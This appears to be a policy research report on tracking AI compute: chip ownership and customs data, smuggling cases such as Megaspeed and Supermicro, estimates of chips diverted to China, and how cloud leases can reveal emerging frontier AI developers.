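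Customs data are better at locating chips by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses them to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. A newcomer's $1.2 billion of servers would be hard to notice among American imports but obvious in the monthly data of a country that normally imports few servers. Those data still wouldn't show who bought the servers, but some countries' shipment records do name the importer. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government and corporate records to trace the owners of one company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips.

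### Owners who are not users, and chips that nobody sells

Even a perfect list of chip owners would have missed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's leading developers. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing power the two use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and the ownership data list it under those companies. A newcomer that rents its chips would also be missing, and finding it requires evidence about leases instead of sales. Conversely, a neocloud with a hundred small tenants can look like an emerging developer in sales records.

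Chips that a company designs for itself never pass through an ordinary sale. Google holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three quarters of Google's share to its TPUs. Researchers can still count TPUs because another listed company, Broadcom, supplies them to Google. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e. Epoch AI also counts Amazon's Trainium chips and assigns them all to Amazon, but it leaves out the far smaller number of chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves.

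Until recently, analysts could safely assume that Google owned every TPU. Broadcom has since planned to sell TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic, and Epoch AI expects to have to revise its method. A newcomer could therefore get accelerators from outside Nvidia and AMD. It could also commission its own design, but that takes years, and the chips would still have to be made by TSMC or a similar manufacturer.

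Chinese-made chips are harder to account for because their sales don't appear in American company filings. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to "China" without a breakdown by company. Its median estimate of Chinese companies' official Nvidia purchases is 400,000 H100e. That leaves about 700,000 of the 1.12 million in the table, mostly Huawei's, which is enough to give 23 newcomers 30,000 each.

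Developers seldom fill this gap themselves. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. Among notable laboratories, only Zhipu AI, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, had disclosed that it trained on Ascend chips. DeepSeek has reportedly trained on them too, but its model documentation doesn't mention it. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) describes a reported DeepSeek plan to install 160,000 Ascend chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. If the report is accurate, one of the largest purchases by any Chinese developer became public through the press and would not have appeared in Nvidia's order book.

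The blind spot is small by world standards. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. But a newcomer needs so little of the world's total that even 1% of Nvidia's output could supply several. Memory purchases are probably the best signal to watch here, because Huawei's dependence on foreign suppliers limits its production.

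### Requiring sellers to report

Nvidia and the server manufacturers already hold most of the information that outside researchers try to reconstruct. A government could require them to report every customer whose purchases pass some threshold, say 1,000 H100 equivalents. A new developer that bought 30,000 would then appear in the reports. To catch buyers who split their orders, the threshold would have to apply to each customer's cumulative purchases from all sellers.

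A chip registry goes further by following each accelerator after the first sale. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track production. In the version they consider sufficient, inspectors would follow every new chip from the factory through packaging to an approved data centre, and any transfer outside the system would be denied by default. The main advantage of a registry is that it works for small clusters as well as large ones, whereas satellites miss small facilities.

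A registry that covers only new chips would leave out the millions already in use, but their share of the world's stock would shrink quickly. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold before the registry began would make up 38% of it after one year and 15% after two. These older chips could still support a serious AI effort, so the rules would also need to cover resale.

Companies have good reasons to object to a list of who is buying how many chips. If it leaked, it would reveal their plans to competitors, and foreign intelligence services would want a copy. Governments outside the United States may not accept an American agency keeping records of their national projects. Koopmanschap and Barten set these legal and commercial problems aside and judge only whether tracking is technically feasible, so their confidence in it is not evidence that anyone would agree to it.

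Reporting rules may also push buyers towards sellers who don't report. Hart writes that export controls have already led Chinese buyers to avoid American chips even when they could get a licence. A developer that wanted secrecy might choose Huawei for much the same reason that Iraq chose EMIS. For now, Huawei's limited output restricts this option.

Sales reporting seems worth having even without a full registry. It involves few sellers, costs little compared with tracking every chip, and would identify the buyers of most of the unassigned 17%. But only analysts inside government would benefit unless the agency published at least some totals. These identifications would also be only as reliable as the sellers' checks on their customers. A registry has a similar weakness if nobody confirms where the chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives this as one reason for American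 policymakers' growing interest in location verification, which helps regulators determine where a chip physically is, and so whether a buyer has moved it away from the declared address.

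## Finding buyers who hide behind resellers and front companies

Nvidia has started to adopt location checks itself. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the company will require them of neoclouds outside the United States, though it has given no start date. The think tank CSET estimates that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, but not to identify which building holds the chips or who is using them.

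Until such checks are common, investigators mostly have to work from records, and a seller's records may name only the first buyer. A buyer can hide behind resellers and front companies, much as Khan used middlemen. But Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs through distributors and other intermediaries, so using a middleman is no sign of wrongdoing.

### Megaspeed's missing GPUs

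Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023 by Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) describes how the company became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

Bloomberg's reporters compared Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's count of the hardware at its sites. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, a figure that Crypto News Navigator traces to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the sites, which leaves about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports, unexplained. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, converts these to about 111,000 H100 equivalents because most appear to be Blackwells. A single developer with that many could do three 90-day training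 runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

The gap between the import total and Nvidia's count could still have innocent explanations. Some GPUs may have arrived after Nvidia's count, or may have been sitting in boxes because a data centre lacked power. The import total combines two countries' records, so a server that Megaspeed moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear twice. The two counts may also use different units, since a Blackwell chip contains two dies and Nvidia has sometimes called each die a GPU. Megaspeed may also have legally resold some hardware within the region.

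Serial numbers and delivery dates could settle most of this. In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A list of serial numbers would be more useful than a new total, but either would be more convincing from a firm that Megaspeed hadn't hired.

Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed leases capacity at many of its Southeast Asian sites to the Chinese company Alibaba, an arrangement that American rules generally allowed at the time. Being able to rent the chips in Malaysia gave Chinese customers less reason to smuggle them into China.

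The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) describes what followed. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June they inspected the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed Huang, then its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. They are still investigating Megaspeed.

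On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. The company now needs a licence for American exports and will probably not get one, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The department's rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), cites only a "significant risk" of diversion, which is enough for a listing without proof that diversion happened. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Two years into the case, American officials have not publicly established where the 50,000 GPUs are.

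### How the Supermicro case surfaced

In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two associates with conspiring to smuggle servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia (Fortune, 2026). Supermicro is an American company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. The buyer, called Company-1 in the indictment, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors allege that about $510 million of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, according to Converge Digest. Supermicro itself is not a defendant.

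In a passage of the indictment quoted by Epoch AI, prosecutors allege that Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" the servers it was buying. BIS put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public.

Inspections can be unreliable. Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled warehouses with dummy servers to deceive inspectors. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes surveillance footage, cited in the indictment, of two people relabelling the dummies before a visit by Commerce officials. An inspector who only counted boxes would not have detected them. Running the machines, or comparing the site's electricity use with the number of servers, would be a much better test.

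At the average price in this case, $510 million bought about 29,000 H100e, close to the 32,000 needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations. If a single laboratory had received them all, it could have finished such a run months before the charges appeared.

Once investigators have one participant's records, they can often find others. Taiwanese officials raided Supermicro's offices in Taiwan in June 2026. The investigation has since extended to workers at a distributor and a data-centre operator, and then to an Nvidia employee, according to *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* (Tom's Hardware). Private messages also help, and *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) covers their use as evidence.

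Some sellers see only a domestic sale, even when the buyer plans to export the chips. Through a company called Hao Global, a man named Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 GPUs from Lenovo for about $160 million. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified its identity and paperwork. Based on Hsu's later plea agreement, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China, about a quarter of the original order. An analyst who treated every suspicious order as a completed delivery would therefore greatly overstate the trade.

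### Signs of a front company

These cases suggest checking an unfamiliar buyer's business activity, staff and owners. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the authorities, Janford Realtor, an alleged front in a case involving 400 older A100 chips, never took part in a property transaction. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* describes a weekday visit to Megaspeed's Singapore office, where reporters found two employees. C4ADS (2026) traced Megaspeed's ownership and found a complicated set of owners with possible ties to China.

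| Sign | Example | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The declared business has nothing to do with computing | Janford Realtor | The owners have a separate computing business |
| The buyer lacks room or power for its servers | Company-1 | Its data centre isn't finished |
| Few staff for very large purchases | Megaspeed's Singapore office | The technicians work at the data centres |
| The real owners are hard to identify | Megaspeed | Investors use holding companies for tax or privacy |
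| The reseller has no authorization from Nvidia | A supplier to a Chinese state institute | The chips are second-hand |

Most of these signs are weak evidence alone, because plenty of honest neoclouds are also young, have few staff and are owned through holding companies. A lack of space or power to run the servers is probably the most useful sign, since an inspector can check it and a company that can't run its servers must be storing them or passing them on. But even a confirmed front company could just as easily be buying for a dealer, a bank or a university as for a frontier developer.

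### Loans, invoices and university contracts

A hidden buyer may still have to describe its hardware accurately to somebody. A lender wants to know exactly what it can seize if the borrower doesn't pay, and a tax office wants invoices.

In November 2026 Bloomberg found a restricted rack through loan documents. Shanghai Shuoyao, a Chinese company, had pledged the rack, which holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, as security for 96 million yuan ($14 million), and the documents included its serial number. Reporters entered the number into a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had built the rack. According to the documents, it is at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are limited to ordinary commercial cooperation, according to Stan. Gigabyte then said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample.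 How it got from Malaysia to Shanghai is unconfirmed, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026).

The rack amounts to only about 180 H100e. Chinese tax invoices revealed a larger purchase. Sharetronic, which sells and rents AI servers, had sold about 300 servers with restricted chips to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. If each server held eight chips of the H100's generation, as servers of this kind usually do, the subsidiary received about 2,400 H100e. That is below the alarm level of 4,000, and without other evidence, a company that rents out servers is unlikely to be a developer.

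University contracts are better for identifying users. In contracts from July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* explains that the chips were often part of large orders for many products, and that regional resellers with no Nvidia licence often handled the sale. These contracts can name both the buyer and a purpose. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s for a "refined communications management platform". Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two restricted chips and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely.

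Neither sounds like a frontier effort, and the quantities are too small for one. Even if all 56 chips were H100s in one cluster, they would complete less than 2% of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in 90 days.

C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. An earlier search by AEOW/INPACT (2025) had found six shipments to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060. C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips mentioned explicitly in the documents. Still, $13.4 million is about half a percent of Company-1's purchases, so searching public records for chip names seems to catch mostly small trades.

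### Servers that Malaysia did not record

Customs totals can point to large-scale smuggling, but they don't identify the buyers or sellers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia.

Smuggled chips can appear in China's customs data because selling them is legal there, so a trader has a strong reason to mislead officials in Malaysia but a much weaker one to mislead those in China. In June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers that the paperwork described as computer parts and found about $13 million of AI chips inside, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). If the servers had gone on to China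 and Chinese officials had recorded them as servers, the gap between Malaysia's recorded server exports and China's recorded server imports would have grown.

Legitimate trade can produce the same pattern. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record their destination. China could therefore record a server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Hong Kong. An analyst should check Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong, and its exports under neighbouring customs codes, before attributing the whole $3.2 billion to smuggling.

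At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. Adding this to the quantities alleged in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases could count some chips twice.

The growth in Malaysia's own imports is weaker evidence. As Shilov notes, Chinese clients are reportedly the main customers of Malaysian cloud data centres, so at least some of the servers from Taiwan probably stay in Malaysia to serve those clients.

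### How much smuggling nobody notices

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The estimate includes undetected smuggling, and its 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first started with alleged diversion cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100e, with Supermicro and Megaspeed accounting for 89%. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations. For Megaspeed, it allowed for anything from no diverted chips to all 50,000. It then divided by the share of smuggling that it thinks journalists and authorities detect, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

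The detection rate is largely guesswork. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, partly because researchers have found detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It gives the 90% interval as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a footnote. A median estimate of 530,000 smuggled H100e and a detection rate of 24.5% imply about 130,000 H100e of detected smuggling after the reductions. The table divides this 130,000 by other detection rates to show how the total would change.

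| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 |

The same cases therefore support totals that differ by a factor of eight. Further indictments won't necessarily narrow the range, because a new case may reflect either more smuggling than previously thought or better detection. Epoch AI reasonably argues that the detection rate is higher than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier sales. But a single average detection rate may be misleading when two cases make up so much of the total. Investigators probably detect large operations more often than a student carrying six chips in a suitcase, and one more undetected operation as large as Megaspeed's alleged one would change the total a lot.

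The second estimate, based on resale, avoids this problem by counting dealers inside China. *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Following earlier work by the think tank CNAS, Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 dealers each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips that year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer, which gives 120,000 chips in total. A few very large dealers could make the total much higher. After adding chips that bypass dealers, Epoch AI gets a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

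The two medians are fairly close, which is some reassurance that the detection rate isn't wildly wrong, though some cases appear in both sets of evidence. Epoch AI also combined the estimates by averaging simulated values from each, which it acknowledges raises the median and narrows the interval. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than either method's own lower bound, so a total near 200,000 still seems possible.

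An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100e, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. This supports Epoch AI's estimate, but the two are only partly independent, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI's resale model builds on the same work.

### What a prepared state could hide

Most of the smuggling in these estimates was probably commercial. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered how much a government could hide if it planned ahead. Its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, imagines that the United States and China agree to control AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. In *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors would trace the others through sales records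 from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The group estimates in its supplement on covert projects that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025. Even the low figure is five times the alarm level of 4,000, and the same percentages would be far more chips by the time of any such agreement.

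The AI Futures Project's estimate of what a state could divert is no higher than the 3% that Epoch AI attributes to smugglers, but it assumes competent American enforcement, gives the state only a year, and leaves out diversion that would produce clear evidence. Epoch AI's total has none of these limits and includes schemes that prosecutors have already exposed. Both figures rest heavily on judgement, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges substantial uncertainty about its own.

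### From a diverted chip to a developer

Proof that a chip reached China seldom shows who is training models with it. One broker, who called himself William, arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese electrical appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, but an appliance maker is not an obvious frontier developer. Other dealers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one described an order of 2,000. An AI laboratory could combine such orders into a large cluster, but so could a cloud company, and many buyers presumably want a few hundred chips for work other than training frontier models.

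A developer that wanted to hide a large cluster might avoid dealers altogether. Epoch AI's median assumption is that 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, which leaves 18%, or about 120,000 H100e, that users obtain through their own arrangements. These are probably the most important chips in the estimate for finding a secret frontier effort. They are also the hardest to trace, because dealers need customers and so talk to strangers, including reporters, while a company that buys for itself can keep quiet.

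Investigators can also start from a released model that seems too good for the chips its developer is known to own, and ask where the remaining computation came from. The developer may have rented enough chips in other countries that it did not need to smuggle any. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

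## Reading cloud contracts and rented capacity

Sales records list a rented chip under its owner, so they miss tenants as large as OpenAI. OpenAI probably used more computing power than any other developer at the end of 2025 and rented nearly all of it from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The median estimate of the total it used, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), is about 1.7 million H100 equivalents.

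Several companies can be involved in supplying a chip to the people who train models on it. One may own the building, another the servers, and a third may rent the servers and sublet them by the hour. In a colocation building, several tenants lease space under one roof. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, say that colocation buildings make up more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. They add that landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are.

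A company can also rent out computing capacity while renting it from others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google for cloud capacity. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for the use of GPUs.

### From a price to a number of chips

Public announcements of leases often give the price or the electrical power but not the number of chips. Epoch AI used both kinds of figures to estimate OpenAI's computing capacity. It calculated 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 from the company's disclosed power capacity, and 1.64 million from reported cloud spending. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

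Anthropic was harder to measure. It reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 75% as much power capacity at the end of that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. The 75% figure may also be unreliable because OpenAI was describing a competitor. An analyst should expect errors of up to a factor of two when converting cloud spending to power capacity.

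For a newcomer, that can be accurate enough. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent GB300s, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, to the American start-up Reflection AI for $150 million a month. Saleem (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its 'Mish-Mash' Of GPUs*, doesn't say how many GPUs that covers, but reports that Google's $920 million pays for 110,000, or about $8,400 each. At that price Reflection would get about 18,000 GPUs, equivalent to 45,000 H100s. At $2 per H100e-hour, close to what Epoch AI thinks Anthropic paid in 2024, it would get about 100,000 H100e. Either number is far above the alarm level of 4,000 and would be enough for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations.

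The reported dates need checking in the same way. Saleem writes that the lease ends in June 2029, after 36 months, but 36 payments of $150 million make $5.4 billion, and the reported total is $6.3 billion. That total equals 42 payments, which fits a lease to the end of 2029. The deal became public nine days before the chips were due, so news readers would have had almost no warning of the capacity, though perhaps some months' warning of a model.

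### What the terms suggest about use

A tenant with 45,000 H100e might be training a model or running a finished one for customers. During training, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so it helps if they are alike, close together and available at the same time. Answering a customer's request takes only a small group of chips, which can be older and far from the other groups. The terms of a lease can therefore suggest which of the two the tenant is doing.

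| Term | Points towards training | Points towards serving |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Thousands of chips at once | Additions that follow customer numbers |
| Duration | A fixed block of months, or years for a series of models | Short renewals, with an option to add more quickly |
| Exclusivity | A whole cluster for one tenant | Machines shared with other tenants |
| Chip type | One recent model throughout | A mixture, including older chips |
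| Location | One site, or a few with very fast links | Many sites, some of them near customers |
| Delivery | One large block on a set date | Small instalments |

Amazon's Project Rainier fits the middle column well. Epoch AI estimates that the project's Indiana campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and presumes that Anthropic was the only or main user. An analyst who knew only this would reasonably have suspected training.

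But Anthropic also took on more than 220,000 GPUs at a single SpaceX site, and its first stated use for them was inference, the running of a finished model. Its co-founder Tom Brown, quoted by Techopedia, announced that the company would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus". The size, exclusivity and location of this capacity would have misled an analyst into expecting training, and only the mixture of old and new chips suggested inference.

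Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell training capacity from serving capacity. In this method, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing them is much the same work as serving customers, so a developer can do a large part of its training on chips that look suited to serving.

The same chips may even switch between training and serving users within a day, which no lease would reveal. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a source who said Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money. Anthropic has also built software that divides its work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, an effort it says took years of significant investment. A newcomer probably won't have comparable software, so the type of chip it rents should be more informative than it is for Anthropic.

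### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's *S-1*, the registration document an American company files before selling shares to the public, came out on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the six months to 30 June, when revenue was $16.3 billion. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of the money went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third to serving customers. On that estimate, research and development took about $6 billion or more in half a year.

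Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion, or 40% of the total, on serving its models. Epoch inferred the serving figure from a reported profit margin, so some of the apparent shift towards research may come from the accounting. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving that year.

These proportions come from companies with very many customers. A newcomer without a product has no customers to serve, so it should be using nearly all of its rented capacity for research and training, unless it is subletting. A large lease is therefore better evidence of a training effort when the tenant has few customers, which an analyst can usually check.

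Final training runs use only a minority of research computing, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which draws partly on figures from two publicly listed Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic's bill allows a rough check. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. That would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour, or about $320 million at the price Google pays SpaceX, which works out at roughly $4.60 per H100e-hour. One such run would therefore make up 2–5% of Anthropic's research computing bill for the half-year. A bill of this kind can show that a company does frontier research, but not whether a particular large run is under way.

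The commitments for later years look even more impressive but need more careful reading. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counts $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027, on terms of one to 20 years, and $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Downing's headline gives a figure of $800 billion in chip contracts, so reporters are evidently not all counting the same agreements.

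Some of these promises are much firmer than others. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver. Another $213.8 billion depends on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, or can be cancelled. Cape Fear Advisors (*Anthropic, Amended*, 2026) found that only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion, or 2%, was due by the end of September 2027. An analyst who divided the whole sum by a price per chip would count a great deal of hardware that has not been built.

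Short-term rentals are better evidence of a developer's current needs than long-term contracts. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term capacity, which costs more and which it buys when demand exceeds its long-term supply. A newcomer in a hurry may have to do the same, and these leases give analysts less notice than contracts signed years ahead.

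The S-1 came years too late to help outsiders discover Anthropic. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's 2023 spending at $433 million. At about $3 an hour, roughly the price of an H100 that year, this would have paid for about 16,000 H100s running all year. The 2023 figure is a better guide to what a newcomer spends than anything from 2026, but outsiders learned it only afterwards.

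A cloud provider's filings can reveal a rental deal before its customer's filings do. SpaceX sold shares to the public before Anthropic did, and WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* found the rental in SpaceX's documents the same month the two companies made the deal. Suppliers further up the chain occasionally give hints too. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from its customers.

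### SpaceX rents out Colossus

SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026 and acquired Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and its larger successor, Colossus 2. xAI had built this hardware while training its Grok models, and an analyst would have been right to treat it as a sign of a frontier effort. From May 2026, SpaceX began renting much of the hardware to other developers.

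| Tenant | GPUs | Price per month |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (first agreement) | 220,000 | $1.25 billion |
| Google | 110,000 | $920 million |
| Reflection AI | About 18,000, at Google's price per GPU | $150 million |

Saleem estimates the two sites' combined total at about 770,000 GPUs, so these three leases cover roughly 45% of them. Anthropic's later agreements with SpaceX raise that share. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once everything is delivered.

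Saleem suggests that SpaceX may be giving up on Grok. One of the article's figures, that xAI uses only 11% of the computing power at Colossus 1, is weak evidence because it comes from a post on X. SpaceX also had a practical reason to let that site go, since its mix of H100s, H200s and GB200s is awkward for large training runs. SpaceX told investors that it had kept enough capacity for its own models, which is consistent with the GPU counts. After Google's and Reflection's shares, Colossus 2 would still have about 420,000 GPUs, or about a million H100e, minus whatever Anthropic rents there. That would be plenty for a frontier effort.

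A count of the owner's chips would have been the same before and after the leases, even though the leases gave other companies control of several hundred thousand GPUs. Counting chips by owner would also have missed Reflection's access to a frontier-sized cluster, all of which it leased.

The capacity can also return to its owner quickly. Verdict reports that either side can end the first agreement on 90 days' notice. By Cape Fear Advisors' reading, that notice could take effect no earlier than early April 2027 for the first agreement and the end of May for the second. SpaceX could then have very large clusters for its own training without ordering any chips. Analysts who watch only purchases would miss this, so they should record when large leases end as well as when they begin.

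### What a cloud provider can observe

A cloud provider knows without consulting filings who pays, which chips the customer has, for how many hours, and how they are connected. It can also measure the chips' electricity use and the amount of data that passes between them and the outside world, normally without looking at the customer's code or training data. Anthropic evidently considers this information significant, since it warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are both its suppliers and its competitors, may "gain insight" into its compute requirements.

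Providers can measure utilisation, which outsiders have to guess, so the simplest figure for them to calculate is the number of operations a customer has run. Laws also set their thresholds in operations, so an obvious rule would be for providers to report every customer who passes 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

Such a report would include many customers that aren't training a frontier model, because the count can be the same whether a tenant is training one model, testing a thousand small ones or answering users' questions. A popular chatbot would pass the threshold repeatedly.

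A usage threshold applied by each cloud provider would miss some emerging frontier developers. A tenant that divided its work equally among four providers would show each only a quarter of the total. Pretraining one model across four companies' data centres is difficult, but experiments and reinforcement learning are much easier to divide. A developer that starts from an open-weight model may need so little computation that it falls below any sensible threshold. If the customer is a reseller, the provider sees the reseller's total and may know nothing about the companies using the capacity.

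The pattern of chip activity is more informative than the amount of computation. In pretraining, thousands of chips run steadily for weeks and exchange large amounts of data with each other, but little with the internet. In serving, the load follows users' daily activity, and requests arrive constantly from outside. Power use can show similar patterns. A provider that combined these measurements with the operation count could identify most ordinary pretraining runs, though reinforcement learning would still be hard to classify, and a customer that knew about the test could add artificial traffic. The provider could then ask the customer what it is running. A developer with nothing to hide can answer in a sentence, and a false answer would at least leave a record.

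### Renting in Malaysia

Chinese developers have a particular reason to rent abroad, because American export rules keep the best Nvidia chips out of China. In June 2025 several outlets reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives containing training data, and had trained AI models there on rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips (coverage collected in the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad*). A Malaysian ministry then looked into whether anyone had broken the law.

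The episode left almost none of the traces that smuggling analysts look for. No chip entered China, and carrying the data by hand avoided a huge internet transfer that somebody might have noticed. Import records would have shown servers arriving in Malaysia, but the customer's name would have been in the data center's rental contracts. Alibaba's leases from Megaspeed and the Thai cloud services that Moonshot allegedly used would be similarly hard to see from China's side.

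For years, American rules generally allowed such rentals. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This is an interim final rule, so it already applies but BIS can still revise it.

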